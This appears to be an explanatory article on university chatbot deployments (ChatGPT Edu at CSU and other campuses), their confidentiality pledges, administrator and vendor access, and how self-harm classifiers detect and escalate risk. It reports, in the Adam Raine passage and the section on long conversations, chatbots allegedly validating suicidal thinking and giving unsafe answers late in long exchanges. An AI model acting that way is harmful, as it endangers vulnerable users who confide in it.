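# Who detects harm when deployers promise not to read user conversations

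## Who can see a conversation when an institution provides the chatbot

Many universities, schools and employers now give their students or staff an AI chatbot. The institution that provides the chatbot is the deployer, and the company that runs the model behind it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft, is the vendor. Deployers and vendors often promise that nobody will read what users type, though these confidentiality pledges usually have exceptions. Users have good reasons to want confidentiality, since they ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and quarrels with their teachers. Some also write that they want to die, that someone is abusing them, or that they mean to hurt somebody. Whether anyone notices depends on who can see the text and who actually reads it.

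California State University, a system of 23 campuses and 460,000 students, has the largest American deployment of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for educational institutions. When Rebecca Ruiz and Chase DiBenedetto examined the deployment for Mashable's *ChatGPT on campus* in September 2025, more than 140,000 students and faculty had activated accounts. No human was watching those accounts in real time for signs of danger, such as questions about suicide methods. According to official statements, neither OpenAI nor the university's administrators had access to a student's chat history.

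A month earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, had sued OpenAI. Raine started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, and before his death he was exchanging more than 650 messages a day with it. His parents allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thinking. It occasionally displayed a crisis line number but never ended the conversation.

Ed Clark, CSU's chief information officer, told Mashable that the university was using policy warnings and training instead of monitoring. It had added wording to its technology policies that warns students against relying on ChatGPT for professional advice, particularly on mental health, and refers them to campus services or to 988, the national suicide and crisis line. San Diego State University, one of the campuses, had introduced training on generative AI and mental health, and CSU was considering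 mandatory training across the system. Administrators had also suggested that OpenAI show automatic pop-ups to users who express "repeated patterns" of troubling behaviour, and OpenAI said it would look into the idea. Policy wording and training leave it to the student to recognise the danger. With pop-ups, software would have detected it, but would have warned only the student, without alerting anyone else on campus.

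CSU has since enlarged the arrangement under a renewed contract that costs $13 million a year for three years and covers up to 675,000 users, according to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. Students can now keep their accounts for up to a year after graduation, so CSU will be the deployer for some former students. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that about 47% of staff and students had activated an account by September 2026.

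### The path of a message

Suppose a CSU student types into ChatGPT Edu that they no longer want to live. The browser encrypts the message before it leaves the laptop, and OpenAI keeps data encrypted on the way to its servers, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Campus network technicians therefore cannot read the message, but they can still see that a device was online. The University of Colorado, for example, keeps users' Wi-Fi metadata for a rolling 90 days, according to CU Boulder's *ChatGPT Edu* notice. At this stage, someone could read the message only by looking at the screen or controlling software on the laptop.

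At Cal Poly, the CSU campus in San Luis Obispo, students sign in to the deployer's account system with a campus email address or through the campus portal, so each account belongs to an identifiable person. But according to Cal Poly's *ChatGPT Edu FAQ*, staff at the campus and the CSU Chancellor's Office ordinarily see only counts of active users, messages and tools. San Diego State University's administrators can also see basic account information, but the university promises in its *SDSU Statement on Generative AI (GenAI) Privacy* that they will not monitor or track anyone's conversations.

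An administrator of a managed ChatGPT account may be able to read, export, retain or delete prompts, uploaded files and answers, where the institution's settings and the law permit, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*. The usual tool is the Compliance Platform, which is available to Edu workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. It supplies logs that an institution can load into its own software for legal discovery or security monitoring. Only a workspace owner, the most senior kind of administrator, can grant permission to retrieve the text of conversations. The platform keeps the logs for 30 days, so an institution that wants them for longer has to keep downloading them. A student can lock a chat with a PIN to stop a roommate from reading it, but the locked messages still appear in the logs.

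Sonoma State University's *Will faculty be able to see or request to see any conversations* goes too far in assuring students that nobody on campus or in CSU will be able to view their chats. That is probably true in daily practice, and CSU may never have granted the permission needed to view them. But a workspace owner could grant it, and Clark told Mashable that the university can request chat histories in a legal matter. San Diego State says that lawyers for the campus or the system would first check that the request is valid, and then designated information security staff would carry out a narrow search.

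The sentence then passes from the account system to the vendor's servers. OpenAI encrypts what it stores, but the vendor's machines must decrypt the sentence because the model needs readable text to answer it. At this point the sentence may be examined by a classifier, which is software that assigns a message or conversation to a category, such as self-harm risk, usually with a score. When the score passes a set threshold, the classifier creates a record called a flag. ConductAtlas' *Automated Content Classification of Business Data* reproduces a clause in which OpenAI reserves the right to run any business data through automated classifiers. OpenAI describes the results as metadata that contain none of the original text.

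*Evaluating ChatGPT Enterprise for "Learn-a-Lot!"*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), quotes OpenAI's terms for Enterprise and Edu customers, which allow authorised employees to open a conversation to resolve an incident, to recover it with the customer institution's explicit permission, or to comply with the law. Ordinarily, then, software may process the student's sentence, but no employee reads it. By 2024 the same terms already gave workspace administrators an audit log of conversations. In May 2026 OpenAI removed a sentence that let only end users view their conversations and replaced it with one that lets administrators view, export and delete them, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. This probably changed little for Edu customers, whose administrators already had the log.

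Retention is how long the text stays on a server. On OpenAI's business plans, chats remain until the user deletes them, unless an Enterprise owner sets a limit of at least 90 days, according to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025). Edu customers also control how long OpenAI keeps their data. Long retention lets a court or an investigator reconstruct what a student wrote, perhaps after a death, but it does not by itself alert anyone when the student writes it. It also does not give the student a lasting copy. SJSU, the San José campus, has no option for moving data out of ChatGPT Edu when a person leaves.

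According to Cal Poly, OpenAI runs its operations on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A cloud host could in principle access text in its hardware's memory while the model is processing it, a risk that security engineers take seriously. The host's normal role is to keep the hardware running, and OpenAI encrypts the data it exchanges with its service providers.

ChatGPT's answer then goes back to the student. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and to display local crisis resources, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. A student who calls one of the crisis lines has to explain the situation from the beginning. OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* explains that the lines are independent organisations whose staff cannot open the caller's account, and that OpenAI does not monitor the call.

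Escalation means passing a case to someone who can act on it, such as a reviewer, a relative, a counsellor, a campus team or the police. In the arrangement that Mashable described, it depended on the student picking up the phone. Cal Poly's *ChatGPT Edu Key Health & Safety Information* warns users that ChatGPT can neither detect emergencies nor contact emergency services, while OpenAI writes of improving ChatGPT's ability to detect signs of distress. Both can be true, because software can react to alarming words without anyone establishing that there is an emergency or going to the student's door.

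### Licensed products, institution-built chatbots and private accounts

All of this describes a licensed product, where the institution buys accounts on a service that the vendor designs and runs. Anthropic's Claude for Education is another such product. The vendor holds the conversations, and the institution has whatever administrative access the product offers and the contract allows.

A university can instead build its own chatbot on a vendor's API, the interface through which one program sends text to a model and receives the answer. The student types into the university's software, which forwards the text to the vendor. As the deployer, the university can store the messages, run its own classifier over them or discard them at once, so a promise not to read them applies to a system it controls. The vendor may know less about the student than it would with a licensed product, because the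 university decides whether to send identifying information. The vendor may also keep less. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy* reports that OpenAI deletes API inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, and that qualifying customers can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request. If the university also stores nothing, no one can look back at a conversation. Within CSU this option is largely closed for now. Cal Poly's licence does not include the API, and Chico State's *ChatGPT Edu Frequently Asked Questions* cites privacy as the reason for keeping API access off.

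OpenAI's consumer terms apply to accounts that students open for themselves, and the university ordinarily has no administrative access to them. These accounts matter greatly to any plan for detecting harm because most students use them. CSU surveyed its students, staff and faculty in the autumn of 2025 and received more than 94,000 responses. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reported that about 84% of the students used ChatGPT, but only about a quarter of those used the version that CSU pays for, and the vast majority used the free one. Roughly one student respondent in five therefore used the CSU version. Activations have probably risen since, and some students will use both versions. But even if CSU read every ChatGPT Edu conversation, it would not see what students write in their free accounts.

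Users can easily mistake one kind of account for another, and a student in distress is unlikely to check which kind they are using before typing. Cal Poly allows people who do not qualify for ChatGPT Edu to open an ordinary account with their campus email address and a password they choose, but the Edu protections do not apply. OpenAI lets a person stay signed in to both a managed and a personal account and switch between them, though the chats stay separate. A self-managed account can also become a managed one later if the institution claims the email domain, and the institution's administrator may then gain access to the account's data.

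### Which harms are at issue

A user who talks about suicide or self-injury is the person in danger, and someone has to reach them quickly. A user who describes abuse by a partner, a parent or a teacher is in danger from someone else, and a well-meant call to the wrong relative or member of staff can make the danger worse. When a user threatens others, the likely victim takes no part in the conversation and never agreed to any pledge about it. Misuse of the chatbot, such as for fraud or breaking into computers, concerns what the user gets it to produce. Vendors have their own reasons to look for misuse. OpenAI, for example, forbids it in its usage policies and reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the authorities.

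The exceptions CSU has described cover some of these harms much better than others. Clark gave suspected illegal activity and police requests as examples of a legal matter. San Diego State lists demands from courts or law enforcement and critical threats to its computer systems. These exceptions cover serious misuse, and they may cover a threat against another person once somebody has reported it. But a student who is suicidal or being beaten by a partner has usually broken no law and attacked no system, so the exceptions would not normally lead anyone to open that student's conversation. They also depend on somebody already suspecting something.

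### How many students turn to AI for support

The need is large, though its size is uncertain. In November, the University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) announced a survey of 2,020 students. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) reports that 25.1% of them had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months. The share was more than a third among students with very low wellbeing, and students who had declared a disability were also more likely to report such use. Some wanted advice when distressed or help understanding their own mental health. *One in four students use AI for mental health support* (Waterman, 2026) reports that 8.6% of respondents regarded the AI as a personal therapist or coach.

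The researchers, who published in *JMIR Mental Health*, invited every student at one university, and 9.1% took part. Students with something to report on the subject may have been more likely to answer, so the one-in-four figure could be too high for Bath and may not hold elsewhere. The response rate implies about 22,000 invitations. Even if none of the students who ignored the survey had used AI in this way, the roughly 500 who said they had would be about 2% of the student body. The true share is very likely higher, since that assumption is extreme.

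Surveys of other groups give mixed support. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a national sample that included young adults. As cited in *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, it found that 13% overall and more than 22% of those aged 18 to 21 had used generative AI for such advice. The latter figure is close to the Bath figure for people of about the same age. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in England in which nearly 3% of adolescents had turned to chatbots for such support, with markedly higher use among vulnerable young people. Age probably explains part of the gap, and differences in the questions may explain more. The figures Bath announced cover AI tools in general and do not show how many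 of the students were using an account provided by their university.

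## What a promise not to read conversations covers

A student who is deciding whether to type something private into a university chatbot usually has only a short privacy notice to go on. "We do not read your conversations" sounds like one promise, but it can stand for any of six:

- The deployer's staff will not routinely read conversations.
- The vendor's staff will not read them.
- No software will scan them for particular kinds of content.
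- Nobody will store them after the chatbot has answered.
- The vendor will not use them to train its models.
- Neither the deployer nor the vendor will disclose them to outsiders, such as courts, the police or journalists.

An institution can keep some of these promises without making the others. For example, its staff might never open a conversation, even though the vendor's software scores every message for signs of self-harm. Or the vendor might not use conversations for training, but an administrator might read them every evening.

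When a student types that they no longer want to live, the promise about scanning matters most. If staff do not read conversations but software scans them, a classifier can still flag the message. If neither happens, no one will know unless the student also tells a person. Universities promise most firmly that conversations will not be used for training, but that promise does not affect whether anyone notices the message. Stanislaus State's *What are the privacy and security policies for ChatGPT?* cites wording in CSU's agreement with OpenAI that rules out training. That wording is useful because OpenAI otherwise lets an administrator opt in to sharing data from managed accounts to improve its models.

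### What the universities promise

San Diego State University makes an unusually broad promise. Except in cases of legal demands and cyber threats, neither the university nor CSU will "monitor, access, or track" individual interactions with ChatGPT Edu, Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot. The promise does not bind the three vendors, whose staff and software work under their own terms. OpenAI offers Edu customers the Compliance Platform, which lets authorised people retrieve conversations, so students rely on the university's decision not to use it. The university says monitoring would be contrary to the tools' "enhanced privacy architecture", which makes that decision sound like a technical limit.

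CU Boulder makes a stronger claim, telling users that it "cannot see individual conversations". It says it does collect records about each person, including their name, email address, department, first and last active days, message count and rank by message volume. The university says it uses this information to understand adoption and fix reported faults. In principle, the counts could also hint at trouble. A student who wrote 650 messages a day, as Adam Raine did, would probably rank near the top of the campus. But so would a student debugging a large program, and nobody could tell the two apart from the counts alone.

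CU Boulder states in its user FAQ that staff and faculty cannot view chats "except when necessary for legal or compliance purposes", in which case campus IT security staff may obtain specific data from OpenAI. The exception shows that "cannot" refers to a rule against viewing chats, not an inability to view them.

The University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS) uses ChatGPT Edu under the same system-wide agreement and is more open about it. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, UCCS promises not to monitor individual interactions but keeps the right to audit them in "isolated and limited cases". It gives public-records requests, court orders and investigations of possible policy violations as reasons for access. A policy investigation needs no court order or outside request, so the university could presumably read a student's conversations over suspected cheating. The University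 of Maine System's *ChatGPT EDU FAQ* has almost the same wording as UCCS's. UCCS does not list the isolated cases, which might include checking on a student whose friends fear a suicide attempt. San Diego State's narrower exceptions would not allow such a check.

Duke's promise restricts access to students' conversations but still allows it with approval. According to Duke's *ChatGPT Edu: Why the version you use matters*, faculty have no access to students' ChatGPT Edu conversations, and anyone who wants student data needs "high-level approval". Staff who access it without approval risk dismissal, and Duke is the only one of the four universities to mention a penalty. But the text is a news item by an undergraduate intern in the IT office, not a policy, and it doesn't specify who gives the approval or on what grounds.

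### What OpenAI reserves for itself and for administrators

While a student is signed in to a managed account, the institution's own agreement applies instead of OpenAI's general terms of use and privacy policy. OpenAI tells users to ask their administrator for a copy, but few students will, so it matters what the universities leave out of their notices.

None of the four mentions automated scanning. But OpenAI reserves the right to run classifiers over business data for purposes that include learning how customers use its services, according to the clause that ConductAtlas reproduces. A university therefore cannot promise on OpenAI's behalf that nothing will scan a conversation. The clause permits scanning but does not show that OpenAI currently checks Edu conversations for suicide risk.

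Whether OpenAI's employees may read a conversation depends on the product. The Edu terms allow it only to resolve incidents, to recover conversations with permission, and to comply with the law. For data sent through the API, ConductAtlas quotes a longer list of purposes, which includes engineering support and investigating potential abuse of the platform. Specialised outside contractors may also have access. A university that builds its own chatbot through the API controls its own copy of the conversations, but abuse investigators may be able to read what students write, which the Edu terms, read literally, don't allow. OpenAI could argue that a dangerous conversation is an "incident" under the Edu terms, although the word most naturally means a technical or security fault.

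The ordinary dashboard in OpenAI's workspace analytics shows usage totals, but administrators with the right permission can get far more. When OpenAI launched its compliance interface for Enterprise customers, it said the interface supplied time-stamped conversations, uploaded files and "memories", details that ChatGPT has stored about a user. ConductAtlas' *Enterprise Administrator Content Access and Logging* reproduces a service term that makes Enterprise customers responsible for obtaining users' consent before administrators access, share or remove content. A university would find it hard to meet a similar term if it had told its students that it could not see their chats.

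The university may find out about even a personal account. ConductAtlas' *Business Account Administrator Access to User Content* reproduces a privacy-policy clause in which OpenAI says it may tell an organisation when someone has opened an account with one of the organisation's email addresses. The clause also allows OpenAI to share some account information, such as the address, but not the chats.

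OpenAI reworded its enterprise privacy terms twice in mid-2026, and the changes are easy to overinterpret. In May, along with the new wording on administrators' access to conversations, OpenAI moved control over retention from individual users to administrators, according to ConductAtlas. Which plan the altered passage governed is unclear. It was probably not Edu, because the old wording, which let only end users view their conversations, conflicts with the Enterprise and Edu terms that a user quoted in the forum thread *Can the ChatGPT team admin see the private chats of the employees*. ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller organisations, is more likely, but the position there is also unclear. OpenAI tells customers in *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* that usage analytics do not let administrators read chats and that the plan has no data export.

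The current position is clearer for Edu accounts, which OpenAI's notice on administrators' powers covers by name. A student should therefore assume that the power exists, whether or not the university uses it.

The May revision also widened an exception to deletion, which may matter more for detecting danger. OpenAI had promised to remove deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. It can now also keep them when that is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". "Third party" describes the possible victim of a threat much better than the user, so OpenAI could rely on the exception to keep a deleted threat against a roommate but could hardly use it to keep a deleted suicide note.

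In July, OpenAI changed its statement that administrators "control" how long data is kept to say that they "can control" it. This was more likely a stylistic edit, because an administrator who has a retention setting can control retention, and OpenAI had listed that control among its commitments to Edu customers in January. ConductAtlas suggests instead that the control may have become conditional.

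### "Cannot see" and "chooses not to look"

An institution cannot see a conversation if no readable copy exists or if only someone else can unlock it. ChatGPT Edu meets neither condition, because a workspace owner can let someone retrieve the stored text. When a university using ChatGPT Edu says it cannot see its students' chats, it means either that nobody on campus currently has that permission or that the people who have it follow a rule against using it.

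After a lawsuit or a shooting on campus, a university can reverse a decision not to read conversations within an afternoon, but it cannot recover text that nobody kept. Administrators may also want to look for more ordinary reasons. In the *Can the ChatGPT team admin see the private chats of the employees* thread, an administrator who could not see colleagues' chats wished for the option, partly to audit their work. Access can also help in an emergency. If a student goes missing, staff who have merely chosen not to look can still open the student's last conversations if their rules allow it. Being unable to look protects the student's secrets but removes that option.

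Users can do little to check whether an institution keeps its pledge. OpenAI logs every authenticated request to the compliance interface, so an improper search should leave a record, but OpenAI holds the log and students don't see it. A university that wanted students to believe its pledge could publish how often it used the interface each year and for what kinds of reasons.

### When the law compels access

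Courts can override most pledges. A subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, can go to the university or to OpenAI. Cal Poly warns users that CSU's legal obligations may require access to their data. San Diego State says the results of a search are for the court or agency that requested them, or for protecting the university's data and systems. It does not say what a searcher should do if they find a suicide plan while looking for something else.

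Deleting a chat helps the student only partly. CU Boulder tells users that OpenAI schedules a deleted chat for permanent removal within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security obligations. If the institution has already downloaded the conversation through the compliance interface, it presumably still has its copy.

Students may also overestimate the legal protection of what they confide. Lubbe and Epstein (2025) point out in *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy, but the Conversations Lack Privacy* that legal privilege protects a therapist's notes from disclosure in court but does not cover chatbot transcripts. They worry that a survivor of sexual assault may first ask a chatbot whether what happened counts as assault, and that a defence lawyer could later present the question as doubt about whether it happened. They do not report a case, but the danger is plausible because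 lawyers already exploit inconsistencies in survivors' accounts.

Public-records law lets journalists and other members of the public request records without suing anyone. UCCS explains that the Colorado Open Records Act gives the public access to public employees' work-related records, and that using ChatGPT Edu does not change whether a record is public. The exceptions include student records and personnel information. A professor's draft of a departmental plan might therefore be released, but a student's conversation should normally stay private, partly because of FERPA, the federal student-privacy law. State public-records laws generally apply to public bodies, so a private university such as Duke faces fewer such requests.

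On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those it had promised to delete, as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. A preservation order does not by itself give anyone else the right to read the material. OpenAI appealed, saying that the order "fundamentally conflicts with the privacy commitments" it had made. Lubbe and Epstein, writing in August while the order was in force, described it as preserving every message indefinitely.

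OpenAI told customers that the order to save conversations did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with zero data retention. So the order covered the free accounts that most CSU students used, but not CSU's licensed accounts. The duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, although OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside.

### Whether software can read

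Most pledges are about people, but software does nearly all the detection. Suppose a classifier labels a student's message "self-harm, high risk" and then deletes its copy of the text, and no person ever looks at the label. The best argument that nobody has read the message is that the chatbot has to process every word to answer, so if processing counted as reading, its first reply would break every pledge. A sensible user must therefore take the pledge to be about people, and in this case no person has learned anything.

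Scanning is more clearly covered by a separate promise than by stretching the word "read". The best argument for counting it as reading is that the model processes a message because the student asked it something, while the classifier processes it to sort students for somebody else's benefit. The classifier can also do this to every message on campus, which no staff of human readers could manage. The student may reasonably object to being sorted, whether or not a person does the sorting, but that is an objection to scanning. The exact verbs in a promise matter because, if San Diego State ran such a classifier itself and kept the labels by student, it would be hard to deny that it was monitoring and tracking individual interactions, even though its staff had read nothing.

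Now suppose a counsellor receives the label with the student's name but none of the text. This is a safety signal, a flag passed on with only its category and severity. The argument for it is that the counsellor sees none of the student's words and learns nothing about their diagnosis, partner or quarrels at home, just as a smoke alarm shows a porter which room to visit but not what is in it. The argument against it is that the label still reveals the gist of what the student wrote. If a clerk opened students' letters and told the dean which writers were suicidal, the dean could not claim to have respected their confidence because he had never seen a letter himself.

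The objection is strong because such labels, which OpenAI describes as mere metadata, reveal a message's meaning even without its wording. "High risk of self-harm" next to a name may be the most sensitive fact in the conversation. A university that sends such labels can truthfully say that its staff do not read chats, but it cannot call the chats confidential without also telling students about the labels.

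A reviewer who reads one flagged excerpt has read part of a conversation in the ordinary sense. The best argument that this doesn't break the pledge is that users understand it as a promise against general surveillance. On this view, an employee who reads only the passage that raised an alarm is not watching anybody. UCCS seems to reason this way when it promises not to monitor but keeps a right to audit. Review may also benefit the student, because a reader can notice that the alarming sentence comes from an essay on *Hamlet* and call off a visit that the label alone would have triggered.

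But the excerpt is still that student's words, and leaving thousands of other students' messages unread doesn't help that student. An institution that wants people to review flagged excerpts has to announce this beforehand and say who will read them, how much of the conversation those readers will see, and what kind of flag allows it. UCCS could do this by specifying its isolated and limited cases, but San Diego State would have to rewrite its pledge.

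## Automatic detection by the vendor

Software has to detect a problem before a counsellor can receive a label or a reviewer can open an excerpt. On a licensed product, the vendor runs that software because its servers hold the student's text. OpenAI and Anthropic have partly described how their systems work. Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, has published more, including an audit of real conversations.

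### From a message to a flag

Suppose again that a student types that they no longer want to live. The chatbot's reply is the earliest safeguard. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company has trained its models since early 2023 to answer such messages with empathy and not to give self-harm instructions. Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, by rewarding appropriate answers. It also uses a system prompt, a set of instructions that Claude receives before every conversation on Claude.ai. A good reply may help the student, but it creates no record that anyone could count, review or pass on.

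A separate classifier creates that record. It checks every message, so it has to be fast and use little computing power. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version in Ash. The first stage turned each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used it to pick out messages that might concern suicide or self-harm. Slingshot tuned this stage to miss as few of these messages as possible and accepted that it would raise false alarms. A slower language model then checked the selected messages and discarded the false alarms. This saves a lot of computing power, but the slower model never checks messages that the first stage missed.

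Some dangers show only over a whole conversation. A student who asks how long a roommate will be away probably has a harmless reason, unless they spent the previous hour writing about wanting to die. A model that reads the earlier messages can tell the difference. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains how OpenAI extended this idea across separate chats in May 2026. A specially trained model writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can use them for a limited time if a later chat raises a serious concern.

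The vendor chooses the threshold score at which a classifier flags content. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of real cases the system catches, but lowers specificity, the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT had sometimes shown users content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds.

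### What a flag sets off

Many flags change only what the user sees, so no other person learns that the student is in danger. On Claude.ai, a flag produces a banner with crisis helplines. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude and does not reappear for about two hours. Anthropic sends nothing about the conversation to the helplines. A flag in Ash also produced a banner, and the system monitored the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five further turns. OpenAI uses some flags to change which model answers. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) quotes the company's plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model.

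Other flags do reach a person. An adult with a personal ChatGPT account can nominate a trusted contact. If software detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained reviewers then examine the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short notice without any of the chat. OpenAI also has staff review flags about violence, and it refers some cases to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that these reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time, because software can miss intent and nuance.

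The right threshold for flagging a conversation depends on what the flag triggers. Anthropic's banner appears even when a user is writing fiction about suicide or asking how to help a friend, and the company says it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone. That is sensible for a banner, which the user can dismiss with a click. A mistaken call to a parent or a dean is harder to undo, and it may reveal something the student had told nobody. A university that forwarded banner flags to its counsellors would be using a threshold that the vendor had chosen for a much milder intervention.

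### Which steps run on institutional accounts

The model's trained replies almost certainly carry over to ChatGPT Edu, since the training is part of the model. It is much less clear whether the other safeguards apply to Edu, or whether OpenAI looks for signs of self-harm when it classifies business data. OpenAI describes its safety summaries and its review of violent threats as features of ChatGPT in general, without mentioning Edu. The review of threats is especially hard to reconcile with the Edu terms' limits on employees' access.

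OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the trusted contacts feature is not enabled in Business, Enterprise or Edu workspaces. So a student can arrange for a friend to be told about a suicidal conversation in a free account, but not in the account that the university pays for.

Anthropic similarly says in its protocol on suicide and self-harm that it uses automated detection "in its consumer facing application". The protocol does not mention Claude for Education, so a university would have to ask whether its students get the banner. For a chatbot a university has built through an API, it is safest to assume that no banner will appear unless the university adds one. A deployer of any of these products could reasonably require the vendor to state in the contract which classifiers run, what each flag does and whether any employee sees it.

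### How many users show signs of danger

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, by Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), puts that at roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the two groups, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

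These figures measure text, and OpenAI warns that they may change significantly as its methods improve. The 0.15% excludes users who only hint at a plan. It may also include people who were not in danger, since OpenAI does not report how many of them clinicians would have judged to be at risk. A campus rate could be higher, because students are young and many use AI for mental-health support, or lower, because students may discuss private matters on their personal accounts instead.

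### How well classifiers perform

The published tests give very different results depending on the messages they use. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) compared a crisis filter from Verily, the health-technology company where most of them work, with moderation models from OpenAI and NVIDIA. They used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of them expressing crises such as suicide, abuse, psychosis or violence, and two clinicians labelled the messages. Verily's filter caught 99.0% of the crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other messages. OpenAI's model flagged only one harmless message but missed 523 of the 900 crises. NVIDIA's missed 217 crises and flagged 220 harmless messages.

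Nelson and colleagues then ran the filters on 794 mental-health messages from a dataset that NVIDIA had published. OpenAI's model now caught 88.2% of crises and wrongly flagged 10.1% of the harmless messages, while Verily's caught 98.2% and wrongly flagged 14.1%. False alarms probably increased mostly because the harmless messages in the first test were about things like appointments and billing, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis. Real campus traffic would fall between the two tests, with a lot of coursework and some essays about suicide.

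OpenAI's model also caught fewer than 10% of messages in its weakest crisis category, partly because its categories do not match the ones in the test. A university that builds its own chatbot and adds a general moderation model should therefore check each harm separately. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) offers one way to do this, with examples that clinicians labelled for suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse. The clinicians also marked whether each crisis was ongoing or past, which a counsellor would want to know before phoning anyone.

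The audit of Ash is more informative about real use, although most of its authors worked for Slingshot. Stamatis and colleagues sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them for research. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's own classifier had not, and confirmed 80 missed cases. In 77 of them the chatbot had still given the user crisis resources, and the other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. The chatbot's trained replies therefore made up for nearly all of the classifier's misses as far as the user was concerned, but a counsellor who relied on the classifier for alerts would not have heard about any of the 80 cases.

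The researchers also asked clinicians to review 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's results. The clinicians found six real cases. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real, was 54.5%. Six cases are too few to establish that the judge catches every real case, and the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, runs from 54.1% to 100%.

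In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health chatbot invented medical cases. According to the abstract, which Medical Brief reproduces, crisis messages appeared more often when a suicidal patient described no specific method than when the patient described one. Clinicians generally treat a specific method as a sign of greater danger, so a university that ranked students by whether a crisis message had appeared could put some of the most urgent cases last.

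### How well chatbots reply

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about their chatbots' replies than about their classifiers. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk. The same post described Anthropic's banner classifier but gave no error rates. These scores measure the chatbots' replies, so a university can't use them to predict how many students a classifier would flag. Both companies have also released newer models since then.

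Bentley and colleagues, most of whom work for the mental-health company Spring Health, looked at whether chatbots ask follow-up questions. They simulated 90 conversations between invented users and three chatbots from OpenAI and Google, which three clinicians and a set of language models then rated. The main automated judge found that in half of the conversations the chatbot had not established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. This failure also makes detection harder, because a direct question might have drawn out the explicit statement that a classifier needs.

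The clinicians agreed fairly well, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When they disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The automated judges detected between 77% and 85% of the clinicians' ratings of potential harm. Those figures measure how well the judges detected bad chatbot replies, not the share of suicidal users that a classifier would catch.

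### Long conversations, hints, fiction and other languages

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work better in short exchanges. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. This weakness would most affect heavy users such as Adam Raine. Anthropic's results show a similar drop. Opus 4.5 handled 86% of multi-turn scenarios appropriately, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. In a harder test, Anthropic had its models continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 recovered 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

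By October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it said that newer work had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not give the starting rate, so it is unclear how often the models still respond unsafely.

Hints are also hard to detect. More than 90% of the crisis messages that Nelson and colleagues tested stated the danger outright, which people in distress often avoid doing. One Ash user had explained a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not react, but the chatbot could use the earlier explanation and offered crisis resources. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the performance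 of the model it tested also varied with the suicide risk factor the user expressed.

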